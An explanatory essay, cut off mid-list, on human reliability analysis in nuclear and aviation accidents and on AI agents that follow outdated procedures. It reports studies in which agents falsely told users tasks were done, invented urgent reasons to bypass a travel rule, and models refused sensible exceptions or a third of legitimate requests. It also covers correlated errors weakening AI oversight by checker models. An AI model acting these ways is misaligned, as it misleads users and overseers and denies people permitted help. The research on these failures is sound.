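Simulator studies show that crews can misjudge whether a procedure fits the situation, but an engineer assessing a nuclear plant also needs to know how often that will lead to an accident. Human reliability analysis is a set of methods for estimating how likely operators are to fail at a task. Analysts using the early methods mainly counted steps that operators might skip or get wrong, and largely left out steps done correctly in the wrong situation.

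### Scoring operators step by step

Human reliability analysis developed in the 1960s. According to Simon French of Manchester Business School, analysts at first treated people like any other component in a fault tree, a diagram that traces how small failures combine into a large one. For example, they would assign a probability to an operator failing to switch on a pump, just as they would to the pump failing to start.

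The founding text, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, describes how to identify possible errors in a plant's tasks and estimate their probability. If an operator has a 0.003 chance of skipping a step, and a colleague fails to notice one skipped step in ten, the chance that the step stays undone is 0.0003. The method also covers some wrong actions, such as reaching for the wrong switch, but these are still failures to do what the operator intended.

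An event at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska shows what such scoring leaves out. Late on 3 July 1992, an electrical fault led to a reactor shutdown, and a safety valve on the pressurizer opened and stuck. The reactor was losing water, as at Three Mile Island, and emergency injection started. The plant's procedure was to stop injection if several conditions held, including that the water was at least 20°F below its boiling point. But the pressure gauge on the front panel read too high, which made the water seem further from boiling than it was. The operators followed the procedure and turned off two of the three injection pumps. Two other pressure gauges were on a back panel, out of the operators' sight.

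The mistake had negligible consequences. Dougherty, in *Human errors of commission revisited*, thinks it is hardly fair to call it an error by the operator at the panel, who had no reason to doubt his gauge. An analyst looking for skipped or botched steps would have found none.

Early analysts sometimes estimated the chance that operators would stop injection when they should not, but they usually assumed working instruments and adequate procedures (Reer, 2008, *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*). A French study from 1990 put the chance at about 5 in 100,000. A later analysis, which looked for misleading situations, put it at 1 in 10 if the leak was through a stuck safety valve, as at Fort Calhoun. The two studies covered different plants and defined the failure differently, but much of the gap probably comes from the analysts' assumptions about the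 instruments.

### Searching for situations that mislead operators

The later analysis used ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which the NRC developed to address such limitations. According to the NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007), when highly trained staff with detailed procedures make a serious mistake, they are usually in an unfamiliar situation that their training and procedures do not fit, rather than just missing a step.

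*Aviation Safety Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Miller, 2000) adapts ATHEANA for aviation and applies it to the 1989 crash near Kegworth, England. The pilots' strategy of shutting down the failing engine was good, but they had misidentified which engine was failing. Miller also cites a 1995 NRC report that found 14 events in 41 months in which nuclear operators inappropriately bypassed a safety system.

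An ATHEANA team starts with an ordinary version of an accident and a mistake that would make it worse, either an action or a failure to act. The team then looks for circumstances in which that mistake would be easy to make. A gauge might be out of service for calibration, or a pump might run badly for a while and fail only after the crew has passed the relevant step. ATHEANA's developers call such a combination of circumstances an error-forcing context. The team estimates how likely each context is and how likely the mistake is within it, multiplies the two, and adds up the results for all the contexts.

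The guide gives an example in which a reactor loses the water supply to its steam generators about once in 100,000 years, and the crew must start a backup form of cooling. If the crew has a 0.005 chance of failing, that comes to 5 failures per 100 million years. Now suppose unrelated alarms distract crews half the time, and a quarter of crews are particularly slow and methodical. Both will be true in one case out of eight. If crews in those cases have a 0.3 chance of failing, those cases alone produce about 37 failures per 100 million years, seven times the original estimate. The slow crews may be following the procedure perfectly, but it works only if they reach the right step in time.

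### What the critics say

Most of ATHEANA's critics like the search for dangerous situations but distrust the probabilities. In a 1999 letter titled *NUREG-1624, Revision 1*, the NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards welcomed the shift in focus from "human error" to the situation operators face, but found that the quantitative part "still needs significant development". Engineers can estimate how often a gauge fails, but the committee thought it much harder to put a probability on influences such as training and communication.

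Outside experts who reviewed ATHEANA in 1998 raised a similar objection. *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review*, by Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, reports that the reviewers found the numbers unsubstantiated and too dependent on expert judgement. Forester and colleagues, who developed ATHEANA, accepted much of the criticism.

Reer points out that an analyst can also search too narrowly for dangerous contexts. In one ATHEANA example, the team examined when operators might wrongly cut the water to the steam generators and kept only one context, with a probability of 1 in 10 million. This implies that the mistake is negligible in the other 99.99999% of cases. Yet operators at the Trojan and Davis-Besse plants had interfered with this cooling while their water level instruments were available.

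Dougherty's dispute with ATHEANA shows how far apart the estimates can be. An early example of the method, from 1996, concerned a crew that wrongly stops injection during a small leak. The analysts multiplied four numbers:

- 0.02 small leaks a year
- a 0.5 chance that the water level reading is wrong
- a 0.01 chance that pressure gauges stick high
- a 0.15 chance that the crew stops injection and never corrects the mistake

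The result was 1.5 core meltdowns per 100,000 years. Dougherty objected that a core takes hours to overheat after a small leak. In that time, pressure and radiation would rise in the containment building, other instruments would show trouble, and more engineers would arrive. He kept the first three numbers and cut the last to 0.00025, which made the estimate 600 times smaller.

Dougherty was right that the analysts gave too little credit to later warnings. But he treated the extra staff and later readings as new opportunities to correct the mistake, each with a 0.14 probability of failing, and those numbers were judgements too. The operators at Three Mile Island held on to their mistake for more than two hours while contrary evidence built up. Dougherty thinks later changes to procedures and staffing have made a repeat very unlikely, which is plausible but hard to verify from so few real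 emergencies.

### A formula for a false assumption

A simple version of the calculation needs only two situations, one in which a procedure's key assumption is true and one in which it is false. Let *q* be the chance that the assumption is false. Let *s* be the chance of harm when it is true, mostly from slips in carrying out the steps, and let *h* be the chance of harm from following the procedure when it is false. Then:

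P(harm) = (1 − *q*) × *s* + *q* × *h*

Suppose the assumption fails once in 1,000 uses, slips cause harm once in 1,000 uses, and following the procedure when the assumption is false causes harm half the time. The probability of harm per use is then 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.0015. These numbers are illustrative but plausible. Analysts in a Japanese trial of ATHEANA that Reer describes put the chance that key gauges had failed at 0.0016, and the chance that operators would then wrongly close a relief valve at 0.5.

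| Change | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 |
| Slips cause harm a tenth as often (*s* = 0.0001) | 0.0006 |
| Slips never cause harm (*s* = 0) | 0.0005 |
| Assumption fails a tenth as often (*q* = 0.0001) | 0.00105 |
| Both tenfold improvements | 0.00015 |

Reducing slips does more good at first, because they cause two-thirds of the harm. Once slips have been reduced tenfold, false assumptions cause five-sixths of the remaining harm. No amount of training in the steps can bring the total below *q* × *h*, or 0.0005. An industry that has become very good at following procedures should therefore expect false assumptions to cause a larger share of its remaining accidents.

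### When permission to depart helps

An organisation can also let people depart from the procedure when they think it does not fit the situation. This helps if they notice a false assumption, but they will sometimes abandon a correct procedure.

Let *d* be the detection rate, the chance that a crew departs when the assumption is false. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the chance that they depart when it is true. Departing is not perfectly safe either, so let *g* be the chance of harm after a justified departure and *w* the chance after an unjustified one. Compared with always following the procedure, permission to depart prevents *q* × *d* × (*h* − *g*) of harm and adds (1 − *q*) × *f* × (*w* − *s*). The two are equal when:

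*d* ÷ *f* = ((1 − *q*) × (*w* − *s*)) ÷ (*q* × (*h* − *g*))

With the same numbers as before, a *g* of 0.1 and a *w* of 0.01, the break-even ratio is about 22, so the crew must be at least 22 times as likely to depart from the procedure when it is wrong as when it is right. If they detect 80% of false assumptions, their false-alarm rate can be no higher than 3.6%. A rate of 1% lowers the total chance of harm from 0.0015 to about 0.0013, but a rate of 5% raises it to 0.0016, which is worse than following the procedure every time.

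The break-even ratio depends heavily on *q*. If the assumption fails once in 100 uses instead of once in 1,000, the ratio drops to about 2. It therefore makes sense to allow more discretion in confusing emergencies, when a mismatch is more likely, than in routine work.

The simulator study by Roth and colleagues shows why detection alone is a poor measure of judgement. All the crews that had to decide about injection withheld it, whether or not the reactor needed the water, so *d* and *f* were both 1 for that decision. They did better than the procedure only because the misleading reading occurred more often than the real leak.

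Punishing crews for departing from procedures puts them in a double bind and tends to lower *d* as well as *f*. Better instruments can raise *d* and lower *f*.

### Why a second checker may miss the same mistake

Engineers often protect a system by duplicating part of it. If two gauges fail independently and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. But gauges of the same make, calibrated by the same technician, can fail for the same reason. This is a common-cause failure, as when a power cut made many Waymo cars ask for help at once.

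The beta-factor model, a common way to estimate the risk, assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures affects all the copies together. If each copy fails with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail together is about β × *p*, however many copies there are.

Reer describes an analysis of pressure transmitters that drift high about 3.3 times per 10 million hours and that staff test every 18 months. At any given moment, a transmitter has about a 0.002 chance of having drifted. If two transmitters failed independently, the chance that both had drifted would be about 5 in a million. The analysts instead assumed that 10% of these failures have a common cause that affects both transmitters (β = 0.1), which raised the estimate to about 200 in a million, roughly 40 times higher.

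For a false assumption written into a procedure, β can be close to 1. A second person who checks each step against the same page may catch nine slips out of ten, which reduces *s*, but both people will take the same false belief from the page. To catch the error, the checker needs a different source of information. At Fort Calhoun, the shift's technical adviser paged through another display and found that the front-panel gauge disagreed with the others. He told the supervisor, but the supervisor believed the panel operator, whom he normally worked with.

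### Many copies of one AI model

An organisation that runs many copies of one AI model has a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 copies carry out the same written procedure, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of failing because one of the procedure's assumptions is false. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and a person can probably deal with it. If the assumption concerns something all the copies share, such as the format of a database, then on most days none fail, but about once in 1,000 days they all fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but 1,000 failures at once are much harder to contain.

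A company could use another developer's model as a checker, but different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

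Studies of other tasks have found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not show which one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

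Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how much the models share false beliefs, because two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 10% chance will both have large errors if it happens, even if neither made a mistake.

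Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a case closer to checking, in which two models judge the same claims. If both have the same error rate *p* on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept a false claim is:

*p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, this is close to ρ × *p*, so the correlation plays the same role as β. The 15 models' text answers had an average correlation of about 0.25. With an error rate of 1 in 100, two independent checkers would both accept a false claim about once in 10,000 times, compared with about 26 times in 10,000 at a correlation of 0.25. The second checker is still useful, but it catches about three-quarters of the first one's errors instead of the 99% it would catch if the two were independent.

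Choosing models from different families had a limited benefit. In tests that read the models' internal activity instead of their answers, this cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version of the test it rose slightly. Individual accuracy varied so much that it often mattered more than whether the models came from the same family. Adding more checkers also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that nine leading AI judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

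These studies used questions with known answers and did not test whether models notice that a procedure no longer fits. A model working as an agent can also look things up or run a test. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat agreement between models as strong evidence that an assumption is true.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) distinguishes reliability from safety, which helps explain why reliability estimates miss these accidents. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, while safety means that the whole system avoids unacceptable losses, which also depends on its surroundings. For example, firing a gun may be safe in an empty desert but is very dangerous in a crowded shopping centre, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places.

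One of Leveson's examples is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a storm. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the runway but is dangerous in the air, so the software allowed it only when certain conditions showed that the aircraft had landed. Those conditions were not met on the wet runway. When the pilots tried to use reverse thrust, the software blocked it, as its designers had specified, and the aircraft ran into a mound at the end of the runway. Making the software more reliable would not have helped. Leveson gives a similar account of the first Ariane 5 rocket. Engineers reused a guidance unit that had worked safely in Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew a different trajectory and exploded.

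More reliable components mostly reduce *s* in the formula. The formula can show the limits of improving component reliability, but it leaves out much of what Leveson cares about. It treats *q*, the chance that an assumption is false, as fixed, although that chance can rise as a system grows or its surroundings change. Organisations can sometimes track this with safety performance indicators, which count how often an assumption fails in service. The formula also keeps *q* and *s* separate, but one event may affect both. At Fort Calhoun, for example, the crew had a misleading gauge at night on a holiday weekend, with an adviser from another team.

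A real procedure also rests on many assumptions. If it has 100, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 1 in 1,000. Analysts can estimate *q* only for assumptions they have thought of, and Leveson argues that modern systems have too many possible states for engineers to anticipate or test them all. MERMOS, a French method that Reer reviews, includes an allowance of between 3 in 100,000 and 3 in 10,000 for failures that analysts cannot imagine. That range is based on expert judgement, but leaving it out would mean assuming that the analysts had thought of every possible failure.

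## How AI agents behave when their instructions no longer fit

Like a flight crew, an AI agent can carry out an outdated procedure exactly as written. Researchers have built many tests of whether agents obey written procedures, but tests of what agents do when the procedure is wrong are recent. In experiments by several groups, agents usually followed the faulty procedure anyway. They tended to recover when something visibly failed, but rarely when the software reported success.

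### How an agent gets its procedures

Most agents start with a system prompt, text the model reads before the user's request. The typical prompt described in *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists the tools the agent can use, with their inputs and outputs, and may add rules, such as a ban on certain actions. The agent then calls a tool, reads the response and decides what to do next, repeating this until it judges that it has finished.

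Other procedures come in separate documents. A customer service agent may receive a refund policy, and a coding agent reads an instruction file kept with the project, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to the census *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), the median length of a project's instructions is 818 words, and 98.2% of projects include at least one rule. Many agents also keep notes on how they did earlier tasks, which work like procedures even though nobody has approved them.

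All of these can go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 projects. Tools can also change without the agent's developer knowing. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Todoist, a to-do list service. Some of its interfaces treat priority 1 as the most urgent, and others treat priority 4 as the most urgent.

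In industrial automation, an agent also needs a description of the equipment's current state. Xia's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), distinguishes this description, which the agent receives while the system runs, from the instructions, which a developer writes beforehand. Xia lists the need for a precise description as a limitation of the design and expects people to keep intervening when safety is at stake. An agent with sound instructions but a wrong description would be in the same position as the Fort Calhoun operators, whose pressure gauge read too high.

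### Testing whether agents follow the procedure

SOPBench tests agents on customer service tasks governed by standard operating procedures. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version, with 663 tasks in areas such as banking and healthcare. Li and ten co-authors (2025) later expanded it to seven areas and more than 900 test cases.

Suppose an agent may book a driving test only if the customer is old enough, is eligible for the test and has asked for a valid time. Each condition can be true or false, which makes eight cases, and the agent should book the test only in the one where all three are true. The agent reads the conditions in plain English, while a separate program enforces the same conditions in code. To pass the evaluation, the agent must break no condition, leave the database in the state the program would have left it in, and make the required checks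 first, so an agent that books correctly without checking the customer's age fails.

The benchmark scores agents on both completing permitted tasks and refusing forbidden ones, and an agent can easily do well on one by doing poorly on the other. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compared four ways of controlling an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 40 tasks from each area.

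| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each action | 24% | 98% |
| Program checks each action against contracts | 90% | 98% |

Giving the agent the procedure made it much safer, but it also refused about a third of legitimate requests. The second model stopped nearly all requests, legitimate or not. Long procedures made the problem worse. When a procedure had ten or more conditions, the agent that had it in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks.

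Each contract in the last row is a formal rule that pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the program reports a failed assumption rather than a fault in the agent. Accident investigators often have to work out this distinction after the accident. But the program can check only assumptions that somebody has written into a contract, and one of the paper's examples, a refund rule, contains none.

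Xiao and colleagues wrote the contracts from the same procedures that SOPBench uses for scoring, so the high scores mainly show that they translated the procedures accurately. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software they adapted.

Blocking an action may not be enough if the agent doesn't know what to do instead. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes kept attempting the same forbidden action. In one example, a travel manual allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. Agents without supervision often invented an urgent reason for the trip or never booked anything.

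MENTOR uses a language model to translate a manual into formal rules. A program then checks each of the agent's actions against those rules and, when it blocks one, reports the missing step to the agent. On airline tasks, the share that the agent got right in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, it rose from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini and barely changed for Haiku.

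The translation can also introduce a false assumption. One copy of Claude Opus 5 translated the manual and another wrote test cases for the translation, so they could easily share a misreading. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the translation and the tests doesn't prove the rules are right. They also found a flaw in a different benchmark with almost the same name, *SOP-Bench* (2025). Its scoring program did not read the details of the agents' tool calls and accepted some runs that broke the rules. The hydraulic pump checklist had a similar gap, because it confirmed that the switch had moved but didn't check the pressure.

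None of these tests rewards an agent for noticing that the procedure itself is wrong. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about τ-bench, another customer service benchmark, which counts any departure from the policy as an error. The policies can also be ambiguous or omit unusual cases. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that a benchmark then marks a defensible choice as a mistake because it differs from one annotator's reading of the policy.

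Departures from a policy can also be harmless. Xiao and colleagues examined recorded customer service runs by Claude 3.7, an older model, and found that in 97–99% of the successful runs, the model broke a rule against writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn. The number of departures is a poor measure of risk here, as it was at the chemical plant.

### Refusing sensible exceptions

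In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave people and language models a case in which a customer wants to return a shirt that was already torn when it arrived. The shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, a policy that seems to have been written for shirts that arrive undamaged. The models nearly always refused the return, while 72.7% of the people would have accepted it.

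The study compared 303 Americans with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on ten such scenarios, each with six versions that broke the policy to different degrees. People's decisions depended on how badly a request broke the rule. Most (59.6%) approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models generally refused both. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, and Google's, the most flexible, did so in 48.

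Asking the models to apply an ethical theory hardly helped. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Almost all the people (92.3%) would buy it. When told to reason about consequences, GPT-4o declined because the friend might be upset about the extra cent.

Further training worked better. GPT-4o's refusal rates initially differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. Training on yes-or-no answers reduced the gap to 29.3 points, and training on the answers and reasons of just 50 people reduced it to 15.9. The models trained on reasons also moved closer to people's judgements in scenarios they had not been trained on. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved slightly more with yes-or-no answers alone, so the reasons are not always necessary.

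The experiment measured whether the models agreed with the public, not whether their decisions were right. For example, 83.3% of the participants would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted, but that does not settle whether an automated car should. The models also had to answer yes or no, so they could not phone the friend or pass the customer to a manager. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigid rules may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. Most of the models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

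### Instruction files that have gone out of date

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Mehtiyev and colleagues built 40 software projects in which the instruction file required one coding style and the existing code used another. The agents Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code often mentioned the conflict but followed the file anyway.

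Following the file is sometimes right, since a team may write down a new style before it updates the old code. The researchers added one sentence to the agents' general instructions, telling them to follow the existing code and list any inconsistencies in their final reply. The agents switched to favoring the code, and in all 160 runs they reported the conflicts they found. Asking for the list is probably the more useful part of the instruction, because it lets a person decide whether the file or the code is out of date.

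An agent can do worse with a wrong instruction than with none. In another experiment that Mehtiyev and colleagues describe, agents chose the better way to write the code in 33% of cases when the project had no written standard. They always chose it when the standard recommended it, and never when the standard recommended the worse way.

Mehtiyev and colleagues used real outdated lines from three active projects. In one project, the file gave a command for running some of the tests, but the developers had moved those tests to another folder in July 2026. The line stayed in the file through two later edits. The researchers planted bugs in the code and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix them, with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed. They collected 732 runs across the three projects.

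| Outdated line | Runs in which agents used the old path |
|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 |

The agents used an outdated line in their instructions when the task needed what the line described. Every fix ended with running the tests, so the agents nearly always used the test command. None of the tasks required the file in the last row of the table.

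The outdated command found no tests to run, but the agents had passed its output through a second command that shortened the text. The second command worked, so the system reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check after fixing the bug ran no tests. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in much the same way, because it showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed.

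Unlike the light, the command's output also contained a message that no tests had run. The agents usually recovered within a few steps and fixed the bug in nearly every run. The outdated command mainly caused extra work. Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls per task with it and 5.8 with the corrected one.

But the agents did little to help whoever used the instructions next. Of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, only 21 ended with a report that mentioned it. No agent edited the instruction file or suggested correcting it. The task was to fix a bug, so editing the file might have been presumptuous, but mentioning the path in the report would have taken only a sentence. Similarly, the Lion Air crew who landed safely the night before the crash gave the mechanics an incomplete account of what had happened.

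Deleting an outdated instruction did not always help. After the procedure for adding a component was deleted, agents still went to the old folder in 20 of 80 runs because they guessed the location from how the code was organised.

### Tools that change without notice

The agents in that study usually got an error message at some point, but Xu and colleagues tested agents that got none. They built a simple calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In one version of the calendar, for instance, the list of people invited to a meeting was called "attendees", and in the other "guests". If an agent used the wrong name, the calendar accepted the request and saved the meeting with nobody invited.

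One group of agents completed a task on one version, then a similar task on the same version. A second group switched to the other version for the second task, and a third group had no earlier task. The researchers tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. In some runs the documentation was complete, and in others it left out what a number meant, such as whether 1 or 4 was the highest priority.

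| Agent's experience | Success, full documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88–100% | 63% |
| On the current version | 100% | 100% |
| On the old version | 26–49% | 23% |

An agent that had done the task on the old version did worse than one that had never done it. It usually repeated its earlier request without looking anything up, even when the tool description it had been given listed the new name. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the description and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In 347 of the 348 failed runs with full documentation, agents told the user that the task was done.

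More experience made the failure more common. Agents succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task on the old version, but only 26% of the time after ten. Comair's long experience with the old de-icing rule had a similar effect on its managers.

Telling the agents that the service had been updated raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Telling them in the system prompt to read the documentation lowered the rate to 29%, because they did so on the first task but not on later ones. Placing the same instruction next to the user's request raised the rate to 99% when the documentation contained the answer. When it didn't, the rate stayed at about 25%.

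The most dependable remedy was to have the agent check what the service had saved, which raised success to 91% with full documentation and 69% without. Barshi and colleagues call this the difference between verification and validation. The service's reply confirmed that it had received the request, but only the saved meeting showed who was invited. However, agents that made this check needed more than twice as many steps as agents whose experience was current.

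Agents may also skip checks when they are allowed only a few. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kazuki Nakayashiki in which agents inherited notes containing a rule that was no longer in force. The agents rarely looked at the original record when they were allowed two checks, but did so in 88.7% of cases when they were allowed four.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, report a broader reluctance to act on unexpected information. They left solutions where agents would find them. In one set of tasks, agents read that a command would return the complete solution in over 90% of attempts, but used it in fewer than 7%. The researchers call this a lack of curiosity. The result is weaker evidence about outdated procedures than it seems, because an agent that has learned not to cheat might also ignore a ready-made answer.

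These experiments are useful but still fairly narrow. Most involve coding or office tasks, in which the correct information is available somewhere and a mistake does little harm. None resembles the decision about emergency injection, which the reactor crews could not settle from their instruments.

### Judgement or firm rules

Developers disagree about how much an agent should rely on its own judgement, much as Dekker and his opponents disagree about human crews. One approach is to train models to understand what a rule is for, so that they can recognise when it does not apply. The main argument for this is that no policy covers every situation. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues compare policies to contracts, which economists say are always incomplete because nobody can foresee and write down every contingency.

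The other approach is to set firm limits outside the model. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) call policies written in prompts "probabilistic advice rather than hard constraints". Their company, Skilder, makes a system that gives an agent only the tools its role needs. In one test, a user received ordinary help and then demanded that the agent delete some accounts, saying that a manager had approved it verbally. Models with access to every tool behaved safely in 58% of runs. With Skilder's restrictions, they behaved safely in all 60 runs, and they could not have deleted the accounts even if they had tried. The company was testing its own design in a simulation, but the basic point is sound, because an agent cannot misuse a tool it has no access to.

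A limit enforced outside the agent still applies when the rule is wrong. Skilder's test system blocks refunds above $500, so it would also block a larger refund that the company owed, just as the Airbus software at Warsaw blocked reverse thrust. Agents that use their own judgement can misuse exceptions, as some did when they found that the manual allowed business class for urgent reasons and invented an urgent reason. Since copies of a model tend to make the same errors, an unjustified exception could be repeated far more widely than one employee's mistake.

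Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, combine rules and judgement in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does set. For example, if a business's instructions require formal English but don't anticipate a customer writing in French, Claude should consider whether the business cared about the language or only the formality. But the constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic also tells Claude to be especially careful, when working on its own, about concluding that a safeguard does not apply.

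OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late-2025 versions, gives the most authority to OpenAI's own rules, then to those of the developer who builds a product, then to the user's requests. Some of OpenAI's rules allow no exceptions, while others are defaults that developers or users can change. Within that structure, the model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. Both documents set out what the companies want but are not evidence of how their models behave when a procedure is wrong.

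As with human crews, the choice between the approaches depends partly on how well an agent can tell a bad procedure from a good one. SOPBench uses only procedures assumed to be correct, and the exceptions study used only cases that broke the policy. Xu and colleagues tested the same models with both current and outdated experience, and the agents barely distinguished between the two kinds of experience. The agents looked up the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not the tool had changed.

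## Deploying AI so that failed assumptions are caught

A company cannot count on an AI agent to notice that its instructions no longer fit, so the company needs other ways to find out. The accidents in aviation and nuclear power suggest safeguards at several stages, from writing the instructions to correcting them after a failure. All of these safeguards have drawbacks. An invented example shows how they work.

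An online shop records its orders in a database on server A, and server B keeps an up-to-date copy. An AI agent looks after both servers using a runbook, the software industry's name for a written operating procedure. If A fails its health check for 60 seconds, the agent saves A's error logs, restarts A and confirms that it accepts new orders.

The shop's engineers wrote the runbook when only a person could switch the shop over to B. Another team has since installed software that switches automatically once A has been unreachable for 90 seconds, but nobody has updated the runbook.

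One night A crashes. After 60 seconds the agent starts work and spends the next minute saving the logs. At 90 seconds the new software switches the shop to B. At 120 seconds the agent restarts A, which begins accepting orders again because the engineers set it up that way. The agent confirms this and reports success.

The agent followed the procedure correctly, but both databases are now accepting orders, and neither has the other's orders. If the shop takes 60 orders a minute, split evenly between the databases, then after 20 minutes each has 600 orders that the other lacks, and the shop may have sold the same goods twice.

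### Writing the assumptions down

The engineers could have recorded what the runbook assumes. Each assumption needs an observable sign of whether it holds, a threshold at which the agent must stop, and an owner.

| Assumption | Observable sign | The agent must stop if | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has really failed | Health checks from two separate networks | Either check succeeds | Monitoring team |
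| B has not taken over | Record of which server is taking orders | The record names B or is unavailable | Database team |
| A's data is intact | Disk errors since the crash | There are any | Storage team |
| The failure is isolated | Databases down across the company | There are three or more | Engineer on call |
| A restarts quickly | Time since the restart began | It passes five minutes | Database team |

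The assumption in the second row fails in the example. If that row had existed when the team installed the automatic switch, they could have searched for every runbook that relied on B staying idle. Comair's manual gave its pilots a threshold for ice without saying where the number came from, so they could not tell that it was out of date.

A sign that an assumption has failed is useless unless someone has to act on it, so each sign needs an owner. The FAA had thousands of records of aircraft passing close to each other over the Potomac but failed to review them. The sign should also come from a different source than the one that started the procedure. At Fort Calhoun, the operators relied on a single gauge, which was faulty.

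This takes engineers' time, but false alarms may be a bigger problem. If each of the five checks wrongly stops one restart in 100, together they will stop about 5% of restarts unnecessarily. The record can also go out of date. An automatic check is less prone to this than a written note because it tests the system's current state.

### Checking again just before acting

Suppose the agent looks up which server is taking orders as soon as it starts work. At 60 seconds, it correctly finds that A is. By the time it restarts A a minute later, B is taking orders, so the agent checked too early to catch the change.

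A check of this kind led to a large internet outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, traces the outage to the software that updates the addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find these addresses by looking up DynamoDB's name in DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan of where to send the traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently so that one can carry on if the others fail. Each copy picks up the latest plan and applies it to DynamoDB's addresses one at a time. Before starting, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

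The outage, which affected the company's northern Virginia region, developed like this:

1. One Enactor made its check, started applying its plan and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct earlier but was now out of date.
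4. The second Enactor ran a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

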